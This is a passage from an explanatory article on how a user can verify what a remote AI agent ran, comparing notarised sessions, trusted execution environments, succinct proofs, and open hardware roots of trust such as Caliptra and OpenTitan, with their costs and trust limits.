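1. The start-up's server opens an encrypted connection to the provider together with a notary. Each holds part of the session's keys, so neither can complete the connection alone.
2. The server sends its prompt and reads the answer. The notary helps with the encryption but cannot read either.
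3. The notary signs a cryptographic commitment to the conversation, which prevents the server from changing it later.
4. The server shows the user selected parts of the conversation and hides the rest, such as its access key.
5. The user checks the notary's signature, the provider's identity, and whether the prompt follows the template in the agent's identity document.

| Proof | Whom the user must trust | Approximate running time compared with no proof |
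|---|---|---|
| TEE that runs the model or tool | The chipmaker | 1 to 1.3 times |
| TEE that relays a web request | The chipmaker and the website | About the same |
| Notarised web session | The notary and the website | 2 to 5 times |
| Succinct cryptographic proof | The mathematics and its implementation | 100 to 10,000 times |

A succinct proof is a short mathematical demonstration that a computation was correct. It comes closest to removing the need to trust vendors, but it is impractical for large models. Grigor and colleagues cite about 15 seconds for an image-recognition network with 61,000 parameters, while current language models have billions.

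The researchers say that notarising a session typically slows it less than threefold. That is true at the start of a conversation, but the delay grows because each request repeats the whole conversation. A request to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds without a proof. With a notary, the first message took 2.5 seconds and the thirty-second took 6.6. By that point, four of the five models tested were more than three times slower. The delay would be easily acceptable for a purchasing agent that makes a few decisions a day, and the agent could summarise long conversations to keep them short.

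Grigor and colleagues' demonstration trading agent used notarised sessions for the model's decisions and a TEE relay for public market prices. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when a TEE relay also handled the model's requests. The agent still relied on a chipmaker's TEE to relay prices, so someone who broke the TEE could feed the agent false prices and obtain a genuine, notarised decision based on them.

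Notarisation proves which website answered, but not which model ran behind it. Their design also doesn't stop a dishonest start-up from replaying old proofs, or from requesting several answers and showing only the one it likes. The French company could reduce both problems by acting as the notary itself. It would then take part in every session, so it would know when each one happened and how many the start-up had opened, without being able to read the prompts. It would no longer have to trust an outside notary, though it would still have to trust the model provider.

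### Open designs and the companies that manufacture them

Agents that run their own models still need trustworthy hardware, and several projects are trying to make that hardware open to inspection.

| Project | What outsiders can inspect | Who makes the chip and vouches for it | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra, a root of trust built into larger chips | The firmware and hardware design of that component | The company whose chip contains it | Production chips for data centres |
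| OpenTitan, a separate security chip | The chip's design and firmware | The company that has the chip made | Chips in Chromebooks |
| Keystone, a framework for TEEs on RISC-V processors | The software that isolates the enclaves, and the processor if its maker publishes the design | Whoever builds the processor | Research software |
| Trustless TEE Initiative | The whole chip, including its physical structure, if the plans succeed | Not settled | Research programmes |

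RISC-V is an open standard for processor instructions, but *CoVE* (2023), a proposal for confidential computing on RISC-V, recommends that the silicon manufacturer certify each chip's root of trust. A broker would therefore still begin verification with a company's root certificate, even if it could read the chip's entire design.

Caliptra and OpenTitan both treat physical attacks as threats they must resist, according to *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026), whereas Intel's and AMD's server TEEs do not. OpenTitan, for example, represents "true" and "false" with the numbers 0x739 and 0x1d4 instead of 1 and 0, so that an attacker who flips one bit with a voltage glitch cannot turn a failed check into a successful one. OpenTitan's firmware also lets the chip's owner raise the minimum acceptable firmware version, a protection that AMD's Milan chips lack.

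A root of trust like Caliptra could keep attestation keys inside the chip, away from the memory connection that the TEE.fail attack tapped. It would not protect the agent's data once the processor wrote it to ordinary memory. Most of the processor around Caliptra can also remain closed.

MacDonald and colleagues used AI agents to inspect about 72,000 lines of code from Caliptra, OpenTitan and a related firmware project, OpenPRoT. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security-relevant bugs. Some may be duplicates, because the researchers scanned one part of Caliptra repeatedly and counted each run's findings. The total also includes missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with some further ability. Still, openness alone had not led people to find these bugs. In a separate test on 34 known Caliptra bugs, the system found at most 17, so other bugs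 probably remain undiscovered. Maintainers can correct firmware, but a mistake in the hardware or permanent boot code stays in every chip already sold.

#### Signed reviews and the limits of inspection

Firmware audits can also be tied to a hash of the code. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) proposes that reviewers sign certificates for the exact version they examined. It defines three levels of transparency, based on whether the reviewers work for the developer, are outside experts with special access, or can be anyone in the wider community. Signed reviews would help with closed components such as Google's boot firmware, because an outside expert could examine the code without Google publishing it.

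The researchers also surveyed more than 800 non-experts, who were more comfortable sharing data at higher levels of transparency. This gives companies a reason to pay for reviews, but it is not evidence that the reviewed systems are safer.

The framework covers only software because there is no scalable way to confirm that a physical chip matches a published design. A manufacturer can inspect random samples, but this works poorly against a targeted attack. Suppose an inspector examines 100 chips from a batch of 10,000. If an attacker has altered 100 chips in the batch, the inspector has about a 64 percent chance of examining at least one of them. If the attacker has altered only one chip, meant for a particular customer, the chance is 1 percent.

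The Trustless TEE Initiative is trying to solve this problem. The Ritual engineer describes three parts:

- A signing chip would regenerate its key from tiny physical variations in its silicon instead of storing it. Probing the chip tends to destroy those variations.
- An imaging method called IRIS would let people inspect a chip without damaging it.
- The company Fabric Cryptography would lead work on a complete new TEE.

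The signing chip alone is a four-year programme, and the new TEE still needs a feasibility study. After a reader objected to the claim that extracting the key would be "physically impossible", the engineer reworded it.

The engineer hopes that such hardware will eventually need no endorsement. That seems unlikely for remote attestation, because an ordinary laptop can also produce a key and a signature. Somebody would still have to examine the chip and endorse its key. An independent inspector, or several in different countries, could do this, so the French company would no longer have to rely on the manufacturer to vouch for the chip.
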